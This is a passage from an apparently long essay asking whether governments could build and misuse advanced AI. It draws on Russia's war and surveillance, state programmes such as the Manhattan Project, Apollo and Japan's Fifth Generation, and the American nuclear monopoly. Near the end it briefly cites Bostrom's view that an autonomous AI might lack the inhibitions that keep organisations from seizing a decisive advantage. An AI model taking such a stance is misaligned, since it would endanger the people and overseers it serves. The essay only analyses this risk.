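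These findings are compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues. A camera can recognise faces at a protest even if people hide their opinions. But governments also learn from protests that something is wrong, so AI that prevents protests could leave a ruler both safer and more ignorant. He might keep power for a long time while making worse and worse decisions that harm his subjects. Neighbouring countries could face a weaker enemy, or one that starts a war because it has misjudged its chances.

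### Russia's war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it apparently expected a quick victory. Farrell and colleagues think the decision to invade reflected mistaken beliefs about Ukrainian morale and the strength of the Russian army. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a mathematical model of how a rational dictator can end up so badly informed. In the model, repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

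The Russian government had kept the invasion so secret that many of its soldiers learned about it only hours beforehand. A column of vehicles tens of kilometres long stalled north of Kyiv, short of fuel and food, and by early April the army had withdrawn from the area. That September, Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region in about two weeks.

AI could probably have calculated how much fuel the column needed, but it could not have planned for an invasion it had no information about. If it had relied on the same flattering reports about Ukraine, it would probably also have misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

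Russia later became much better at using drones. In autumn 2022 it began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian Shahed drones, and in 2023 it was making its own version at a factory in Tatarstan. By the summer of 2025 it could launch more than 700 drones and decoys in a night. At the front, Russian units were early to use drones widely that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes the drones immune to radio jamming. In 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a specialist organisation that hunts Ukrainian drone crews and attacks supply routes.

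The army still wasted some of its best people. In September 2024, two well-known drone operators died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their unit. In case they were killed, they had recorded a video blaming him.

People who doubt that governments are competent can point out that Russia planned its war on false assumptions, took years to adapt, and held only about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025. Those who fear that governments will misuse AI can reply that Russia's army learned despite being corrupt and rigid. It bought a foreign design, copied it, and used inventions from volunteers and small workshops, none of which required the whole Russian state to become well run.

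The sceptics seem to be right about a quick conquest, and their opponents about a long struggle. Russia could recover from its early mistakes because it had a large army and several years. But Ukraine adapted over the same years, often faster, so Russia's progress did not give it a decisive advantage. Most of these drones relied on human pilots or programmed routes, so the war is better evidence of how Russia adopts technology in general than of what it would do with advanced AI.

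The same government had much less trouble using AI against its own people. In August 2019, Nikolai Glukhin protested alone by riding the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition and violated his rights.

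## What past state technology programmes show

People who think a government could build advanced AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, while those who doubt it cite HealthCare.gov. Two examples settle very little, so it matters how people choose the others and whether the successes have anything in common.

### Remembered successes and hidden failures

Successful state programmes, such as the one that built the atomic bomb, are easier to remember than failed ones. The American government also spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and never flew one.

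Governments can also hide their failures. In the 1960s the Soviet Union spent 4.5 billion roubles on a project to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and never officially acknowledged it. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how Soviet censors repeatedly rejected an article about the project by a journalist at the newspaper *Izvestiia*. The article appeared in 1989, and only with a minister's personal permission. Until then, anyone counting Moon-landing programmes from official records would have found one success in one attempt, rather than one in two.

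The bias can also make governments look less competent than they are. A government website that crashes makes the news, but hardly anyone remarks that the American pension system pays tens of millions of people every month.

The eight cases below are four well-known successes and four disappointments. In each, a government paid for a technology or industry it wanted but lacked, and the outcome is clear enough to judge. The cases were chosen by outcome to help identify what the successes share, so the even split does not indicate how often governments succeed. Five of the eight are American, partly because American records are unusually open.

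### Four programmes that worked

Scientists warned in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and President Franklin Roosevelt gave final approval for an American one in December 1942. Nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work, so the Army, which ran the Manhattan Project, paid for several at once. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, while reactors at Hanford in Washington state made plutonium. Private companies did much of the work, and the chemical firm DuPont built and ran Hanford. The Army tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, 31 months after Roosevelt's approval.

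The Manhattan Project was fast but expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, an early estimate put the cost at about $148 million, and the final bill was $2.2 billion, almost 15 times as much. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 their leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. Congress can slow a drone programme by passing the budget late, but this secrecy left it little ability to restrain the development of the atomic bomb.

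The Soviet government also built an atomic bomb, with far fewer resources. Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a special committee to run the project and put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. Prisoners mined uranium and built the plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

Spies helped the Soviet bomb programme a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved a year or two. But the Soviet state still had to find uranium, build reactors and make the design work, in a country that had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. It did this brutally and wastefully. The plutonium plant poured radioactive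 waste into the Techa river, from which villagers drank. Forced labour and secret budgets also make it impossible to say what the bomb cost.

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, took place in public. NASA had been considering a crewed landing since 1959, so it had an answer ready in April 1961 when President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. NASA landed astronauts there six times between 1969 and 1972. In *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the Planetary Society puts the cost at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's own total, which the Congressional Research Service uses, is lower, at $19.4 billion, probably because it leaves out some buildings, salaries and overheads. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calculates that spending the same share of American economic output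 in 2019 would have come to $641 billion.

Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society thinks this helped a lot, because space projects that are short of money early on leave hard problems unsolved, then miss deadlines and cost more. Most later NASA programmes did not get such early funding.

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, was a partnership between the American government and drug companies to produce Covid vaccines. The government backed six vaccines of three types, expecting some to fail, and spent about $18 billion by the end of the year. Three of the six had American authorisation by the end of February 2021, and AstraZeneca's never got it. The programme's target was 300 million doses by January 2021, but it had delivered only about 50 million by the end of that month.

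Some of the credit also belongs to work the American government did not fund. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, developed it with the German company BioNTech and took no American research money, but it accepted an American order for 100 million doses, worth nearly $2 billion if the vaccine worked. A government can therefore speed up a technology a good deal just by promising to buy it.

### Four programmes that disappointed

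In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy. It would have had a centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The linked computers were meant to manage an economy too complicated for officials in Moscow to handle alone (Graham 2016, in a review of *How Not to Network a Nation*).

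Other parts of the state did not want the network. An officer, Anatoly Kitov, had already suggested one that would serve the army in wartime and economic planners in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the generals disliked sharing their computers with civilians. *The Soviet InterNyet*, from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, describes how Glushkov took his own plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The finance minister saw the network as a threat to his ministry because a rival statistical agency would have run it. The leadership approved only local systems, most of which could not exchange data.

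The United States switched on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Benjamin Peters finds that the Americans succeeded through well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, while Soviet institutions competed with one another, the reverse of the usual Cold War stereotypes. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he adds that Soviet reformers struggled to account for the informal side of the economy. Factory managers hid reserves and traded favours, and they had no reason to enter this information into a computer.

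Japan's trade ministry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 to build computers that could reason. A programmer would state facts and rules, such as that all whales are mammals, and the machine would work out what followed, making many deductions at once. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project produced working machines, but The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a disastrous failure because hardly anyone wanted them, even in Japan. There was little demand for the software even when the ministry gave it away.

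Not everyone agrees that Japan's Fifth Generation project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that its main purpose was basic research for the whole world and that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. The small budget supports this defence, since nobody could realistically have expected 100 engineers to take over the world's computer industry. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the most valuable part was the planning, which brought Japan's leading experts together to agree on where computing was going. But they agreed on the wrong direction. Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data and owe little to the project's logic machines.

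In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, replied with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its plans included a self-driving scout vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. The vehicle could follow a road at about the speed of a bicycle, but it was unreliable in shadows and changing light, and DARPA abandoned it before 1990. The money also supported useful research on parallel computers and machine vision. The aim of building a self-driving vehicle was achievable but about twenty years too early. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race DARPA organised with a $2 million prize.

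The most recent disappointment, though a partial one, is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in the United States, but the government took more than two years to finalise its first award. The Alexander Hamilton Society's essay *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, which favours a large public programme for AI, concedes that permits and extra policy conditions slowed the money down and raised costs. Intel has put off its new factories in Ohio from 2025 to 2030 or later. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, so the law may yet look better than it does now.

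China has wasted money on chips too. In Wuhan, a company with local government backing planned a factory worth about 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion). The company shut down in 2021 without producing a chip for sale.

### What separates the two groups

| Programme | Aim | Years | Cost and share of national output | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion; 0.4% in the peak year | US Army and private contractors | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
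| Soviet bomb | An atomic bomb | 1945–1949 | Unknown | Special committee, state ministries and prison labour | Bomb tested in August 1949 |
| Apollo | People on the Moon | 1960–1973 | $25.8 billion; 0.4% in the peak year | NASA and private contractors | Six landings |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | 2020–2021 | About $18 billion; under 0.1% of one year's output | Health and defence departments with drug companies | Vaccines within a year, but doses late |
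| Soviet computer network | Computers to run the economy | 1962–1970 | Never fully funded | Competing ministries | Local systems only |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion; under 0.002% a year | Trade ministry and electronics companies | Working machines with few users |
| Strategic Computing | Intelligent military machines | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion; about 0.002% a year | DARPA, companies and universities | Useful research, but not the machines |
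| CHIPS Act factories | Chip production in the United States | From 2022 | $39 billion; about 0.03% a year if spread over five years | Commerce department and chip companies | Some factories running, others years late |

Most of the successful programmes were much better funded than the disappointing ones. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took over 200 times the share of national output that the Fifth Generation project took in an average year. Some of the disappointing programmes may have fallen short only because they had too little money.

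But money does not explain everything. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government funded research into new energy sources. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. The results disappointed most people. The Service blames the goals of varied, clean and commercially viable energy, which sometimes conflicted. Success also depended on private companies and households, which would use a new fuel only if it was worth buying. A corporation that Congress set up to develop synthetic fuels closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

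These and other common explanations can be checked against the eight cases and the Soviet Moon landing.

| Programme | Single measurable goal | Top priority | Science already known | Private contractors | Government as sole customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
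| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but the public had to accept the vaccines |
| Soviet computer network | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, but divided between ministries |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CHIPS Act factories | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soviet Moon landing | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A clear goal seems to help a programme but does not guarantee success. The Soviet Moon programme had the same goal as Apollo and failed. Siddiqi (2004), in *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon*, dates the Soviet commitment to a decree of 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's. Even then, two rival design bureaus were working on different lunar projects. According to a history published by NASA, officials had to tell the bureaus' leaders, Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomey, in 1965 to work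 out how to combine a spacecraft that would fly around the Moon with one that would land on it. The giant rocket for the landing failed on all four of its test flights.

The use of private contractors explains even less. Almost every American programme used them, including those that disappointed, and the Soviet Union built its bomb without any. China also tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, only four years after Soviet advisers had left and soon after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Neither government was well run by ordinary standards, but each could concentrate its best scientists, scarce materials and leaders' attention on one project.

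Whether a programme was a top priority is the only factor that matches the outcome in all nine cases. NASA's current attempt to return to the Moon, Artemis, fits this pattern. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. Artemis had not landed anyone by the end of 2026, nine years after it began, whereas Apollo landed people about eight years after Kennedy's decision.

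Still, once a programme has worked, it is easy to say that it had top priority. There are also counterexamples outside the table. ARPANET succeeded without much attention from any president. The plan to shoot down nuclear missiles that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 had his personal support and roughly $30 billion over the next ten years, but it produced no working shield because nobody knew how to build one.

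That failure supports the argument about known science. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) describes the Manhattan Project and Apollo as engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. This is fair for Apollo but slightly overstated for the bomb. Physicists produced the first nuclear chain reaction only in December 1942, the month of Roosevelt's final approval. In 1944 they found that their simplest design would not work with plutonium made in a reactor, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a much harder one. Still, they had good reason from the start to think that a bomb was possible, whereas the builders of the Fifth Generation had no comparable reason to think that faster logic would produce intelligence.

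The Soviet computer network also shows that a "sole customer" may be many customers who distrust each other. The network would have taken work away from existing ministries, which the bomb did not do. Programmes may therefore do better when few powerful people in government stand to lose from their success.

Fear of a rival also launched many of these programmes, whether or not the rival was doing well. The United States feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany had come nowhere near building one by 1945. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, warned that an all-out Soviet commitment to computers and automatic control would give the Soviet Union a "tremendous advantage" (Gerovitch 2008, *InterNyet*). Twenty years later, alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA get its money. American officials were thus badly wrong at least twice about what a foreign state could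 do with computers. Such fears are poor evidence that a rival's AI programme will succeed, though they do make it likely that other governments will spend money trying to match it.

### Whether AI is more like the bomb or the Moon landing

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In November 2025 the administration launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the country's 17 national laboratories and government supercomputers to speed up science with AI. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society, the order launching it describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

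The main objection is that AI is an input to thousands of products, the kind of general-purpose technology that Ding and Dafoe describe. A country could be ahead in some uses of AI and behind in others, whereas it either has an atomic bomb or does not. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. They think the country that applies AI most effectively across its whole society will win.

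They would prefer to imitate Apollo, which was public and under civilian control. A secret military project, they argue, would concentrate power in a few hands, encourage China to race and make Americans distrust AI. They blame the bomb for much of the public's fear of nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also warn that China is very good at the kind of construction a race would need. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

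Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, pay for research that companies neglect, fund safety work, collect data, build power stations and conduct diplomacy with China. These may all be sensible policies, but they do not much resemble Apollo, which succeeded with a goal as narrow as the Manhattan Project's. Apollo is a good precedent for openness but offers little guidance on spreading a technology through an economy. A programme with seven aims and millions of private customers is closer to the energy research of the 1970s.

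They also underestimate how well the comparison with the bomb holds. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from large plants that a government can find and control. Training a frontier model requires many advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. A state that controls either supply can slow down everyone else. The comparison fails once the work is finished, because a bomb is used up when it explodes, while a model can run in many places at once. An AI with thousands of civilian uses could still have one military use that mattered more than all the others, such as finding submarines.

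AI also differs from the Manhattan Project and Apollo in how much private money it attracts. Chessen and Martell say that each programme consumed about 0.4% of American output annually, equivalent to $100 billion today, but the Congressional Research Service gives that share only for the peak year, so the average was lower. Even $100 billion a year would not give a government the dominance over AI that the American government had over atomic physics, since private investors are already spending on that scale. The federal government's share of American research and development funding has fallen from about two thirds in the mid-1960s to roughly a fifth now.

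In 2025, six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts discussed what part the American government might play in building an AI that could do ten years of AI research in one. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) reports that they were very sceptical of direct government management, because private companies already led the field and employed its specialists. The article recommends that the government set targets and coordinate companies instead, as it did for Covid vaccines. Its author is "certain" that the right coordination would produce such an AI within a year. The vaccine programme does not support that certainty. Drug companies already had promising designs in early 2020, and a trial could show whether they worked, whereas in 2025 nobody had a design for an automated researcher that only needed testing.

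### Ordering from private factories

During the Second World War, the American government relied on others to invent most of the weapons it ordered, and usually to make them. An executive from the retailer Sears chaired the War Production Board, which directed the industrial effort from 1942, and William Knudsen of General Motors coordinated production. The government often paid for and owned a factory, promised to buy its output, and left a private company to run it. The Alexander Hamilton Society says this system produced about $185 billion worth of armaments and supplies, and that the board dissolved after the war, in November 1945.

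The society wants a similar arrangement for AI. A National AGI Consortium would help companies get electricity, permits and computing power, and pay for shared research on safety and testing. Companies would hold most of the seats on its board and match the government's money. It could not sell its own AI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. The proposal is partly modelled on SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies that the Pentagon joined in 1987 because Japan was overtaking them. The government and the companies each contributed about $870 million, and the American industry had regained the lead by the early 1990s. In 1994 SEMATECH's board chose to stop taking federal money after 1996.

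The society probably gives SEMATECH too much credit for the recovery. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan, new competition from South Korea and Intel's success with processors also helped, so it is hard to know how much the consortium added.

Wartime production is nevertheless a better guide than the Manhattan Project or Apollo to how a state might obtain AI, because it began with companies that already knew how to make the product. It also fits how the Pentagon acquired chatbots. But wartime orders took time to fill. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, and the plant had so much trouble that people called it "Will It Run?", but by 1944 it was finishing about one bomber an hour.

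The arrangement also involved compulsion. The War Production Board stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942. When the retailer Montgomery Ward defied the government over a labour dispute in 1944, Roosevelt had its Chicago offices seized, and soldiers carried the chairman out. Companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate, because military spending was over a third of the economy. A government that is a minor customer, as the Pentagon was for Anthropic, can offer less than Roosevelt could offer Ford, so it would have to rely more on compulsion or on the company's goodwill.

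### How far the record reaches

These cases refute the claim that governments cannot carry out difficult technical projects. A democracy and a dictatorship each built an atomic bomb within about four years, and the dictatorship did it while much of its country was in ruins. But we cannot estimate how likely a government is to succeed with AI from these eight cases, because they were chosen partly for their fame, and records of some of the failures that would balance them may still be in closed archives.

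The successes in the table are also mainly about building technology. Apollo needed only a few dozen astronauts to use its spacecraft, and a small number of bomber crews could deliver the first atomic bombs. The Soviet network would have required thousands of offices to change how they worked, but it never reached that stage. The successes are therefore consistent with the view that governments are bad at adopting technology.

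The pattern suggests that a state would find it easier to copy an existing AI model than to build superintelligence itself. A government that tried to build superintelligence would face unfinished science and a goal that experts define in different ways, and its rivals would already employ most of the specialists. Its leaders could only make the project a priority. A government copying someone else's model would be closer to the position of the Soviet physicists in 1945, who at least knew that a bomb would work.

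A mass surveillance system built from ready-made cameras and software would be easier still. The ruler can say exactly what he wants and give it priority over everything else. The police are the only customer, and unlike the ministries that blocked Glushkov's network, they have little reason to resist, because the system gives them more money and power.

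## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

For four years after the Manhattan Project succeeded, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or make the rest of the world obey it. The last premise of the state-misuse argument is that some state able to dominate others would do so. American restraint counts against that premise only if the United States could have dominated other countries, and in the 1940s it probably could not.

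### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

Hardly anyone knew how small the American stockpile was. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). A reference table, Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures.

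| Year | Bombs, official count | Total power in megatons | Bombs, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By the official count, the United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947. Together they had a little over half the explosive power of one large warhead on a modern American submarine.

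The bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed more than four tonnes, and about 39 people needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, no aircraft completed its mission as planned.

In September 1945, air planners estimated that they needed at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, to be ready for war with another great power, but the United States had two by the end of the year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the estimate excessive.

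### What planners expected from an attack

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that planners treated atomic bombing as a more powerful version of the bombing they had done in the Second World War. In their 1946 plan, Pincher, aircraft would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet war industries while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped that a fast atomic offensive would make the invasion unnecessary. By 1948 they expected American and British troops to retreat across Germany and try to stop the Soviet army at the Rhine.

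In Harmon, Rice and colleagues' *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), a committee of six officers assessed for the Joint Chiefs of Staff a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. That was more than twice the official stockpile for 1948. Assuming that the attack went as planned, they estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. But they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe. They thought the attack would confirm the government's propaganda for most Soviet citizens and strengthen their will to fight.

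This judgement was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had already survived something worse. By late 1942 Germany had occupied land where roughly 40% of the Soviet population had lived, and the Soviet Union kept fighting.

The United States might have attempted something smaller. Pimpale's definition of decisive advantage required it only to keep improving its own weapons and stop anyone else from getting them. Groves argued in 1946 that a realistic America would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. But American intelligence knew too little about where the Soviet plants were to destroy them. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still thought that the country would most probably get one in mid-1953.

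### People who wanted to use the monopoly

The best-known advocate of using the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994) traces how his position changed. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. In public he soon proposed instead that countries wanting to avoid atomic war form an alliance and threaten to attack the Soviet Union unless it joined. In December 1947 he said he was inclined to think that Russia would give in. By May 1948 he was writing privately that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

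Perkins considers Russell's position a conditional form of preventive war, but Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to prevent war with a threat. Nigel Lawson, later a British finance minister, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948 and remembered a plain call for a nuclear strike, but in the published report of the talk the call is conditional on Russia persisting in its aggressive policy. The distinction matters for Russell's reputation but much less for the state-misuse argument, because threatening a country with atomic war until it accepts a world government is an attempt to dominate it, even if the threat works and nobody dies.

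The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favored bombing the Soviet Union without setting conditions first: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the remark to Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary in Life magazine, so von Neumann could not dispute it. Later writers usually date the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Winston Churchill's position during the monopoly years is better documented. In April 1948, when Churchill was out of office, the American ambassador in London reported his view that the West should tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

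Some people inside the American government agreed. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the country to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs sent the recommendation to the White House with the relevant paragraphs marked for the president's attention, and did not try to discredit the idea.

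The loudest official calls for preventive war came in 1950. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarized the argument that the United States should attack at once because its effective superiority in atomic weapons would probably never be so great again.

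### The Baruch Plan and the Berlin blockade

The American government tried to use its monopoly to win diplomatic concessions. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made jokes about it and conceded nothing important.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, from the mines onwards, and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. It had reason to be suspicious, since the United States and its allies could outvote it,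 and the United States would keep its bombs and expertise in the meantime. Stalin also wanted a bomb of his own. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

Baruch offered the Soviets a bargain and did not threaten war if they refused. His failure shows that the monopoly was not valuable enough to secure an agreement through bargaining, but it does not show whether Russell's ultimatum would have worked.

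The Berlin blockade tested the monopoly in a crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, where more than two million people lived. The Americans and British supplied West Berlin by air. In July the United States also sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft carried no atomic bombs and could not have dropped them. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

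The monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin, and he kept the blockade going for almost eleven months. It may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, though he had other reasons to avoid a war. He lifted the blockade mostly because of the airlift and a Western embargo that hurt eastern Germany. If American bombers helped, they helped defend territory the Western powers already held, which is easier than making a rival give something up.

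### Whether the United States would not or could not

Harry Truman explained his restraint in moral terms. In July 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. He wrote in his memoirs that Americans did not believe in preventive war. Gentile warns against taking this as a description of policy at the time, since planners wanted above all to win a war and the Joint Chiefs took the idea of a first strike seriously. Truman had also approved using the bomb against Japan, so his objection was not absolute.

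NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, gave both moral and military reasons against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. In a passage Blitz quotes, officials wrote that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". They also estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia.

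The years after the monopoly help to separate the two explanations. By 1954 the United States had 1,703 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union probably had about 150 and few ways of reaching America with them. An American attack would have been far more destructive than in 1948. In a 1953 memo, President Dwight Eisenhower had wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but at the end of 1954 his government formally rejected preventive war. A lack of bombs no longer explained American restraint. However, Soviet forces could still have devastated western Europe, so the United States was not giving up an easy victory.

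This period gives little support to Cowen's suggestion that the United States might behave worse with fewer constraints. American agents helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, after the monopoly had ended. But the period is an imperfect test of his suggestion, because the Soviet army constrained the United States throughout.

The monopoly is also evidence about only one government, a democracy whose people were tired of war. In the same years, Stalin was imposing communist governments on eastern Europe without atomic bombs. He seems unlikely to have shown Truman's restraint if he had held the monopoly instead.

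### Why organisations hold back

Bostrom discusses the monopoly in *Superintelligence* when he asks whether someone with a decisive strategic advantage would use it. He gives several reasons why people and organisations might not.

States value extra resources less the more they already have. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much, even though the gamble would leave it with the same amount on average. People also follow moral rules, settle for good enough or act as they think their role requires. They know that revolutions often turn out badly, so they are wary of irreversible actions that nobody has tried before.

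Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 in which 60 could seize power from the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could turn on the remaining 25, and so on. Each member may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules.

Bostrom's last reason is that conquering the world with atomic bombs would have done almost unthinkable human and political harm. He thinks a first strike would be far more tempting to a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

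Bostrom mainly contrasts human organisations with an AI that acts for itself and might lack these inhibitions. A government that controlled its AI would still have most of them. But its leaders would have less reason to fear fellow conspirators if they needed fewer of them, and AI might make an attack cheaper.

### What nuclear threats have achieved since

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have tested whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. Their *Standoffs* (2017) uses 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

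| Situation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Challenger had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Challenger had none | 32% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

Nuclear powers do not appear to have lowered their success rate by making harder demands. Only 51% of their demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. After allowing for this and other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann find that nuclear weapons had no significant effect on success in either direction.

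Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that threats tend to work when the state making them could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. A nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but cannot occupy it, and using one would outrage most of the world.

These figures are weak mainly because most of the threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, find only ten threats since 1945 in which a state used the prospect of a nuclear attack to demand a change. About 30% worked. If the ten were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these cases are too few to show much about nuclear threats. Reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* add that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear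 weapons, which could also bias the comparison.

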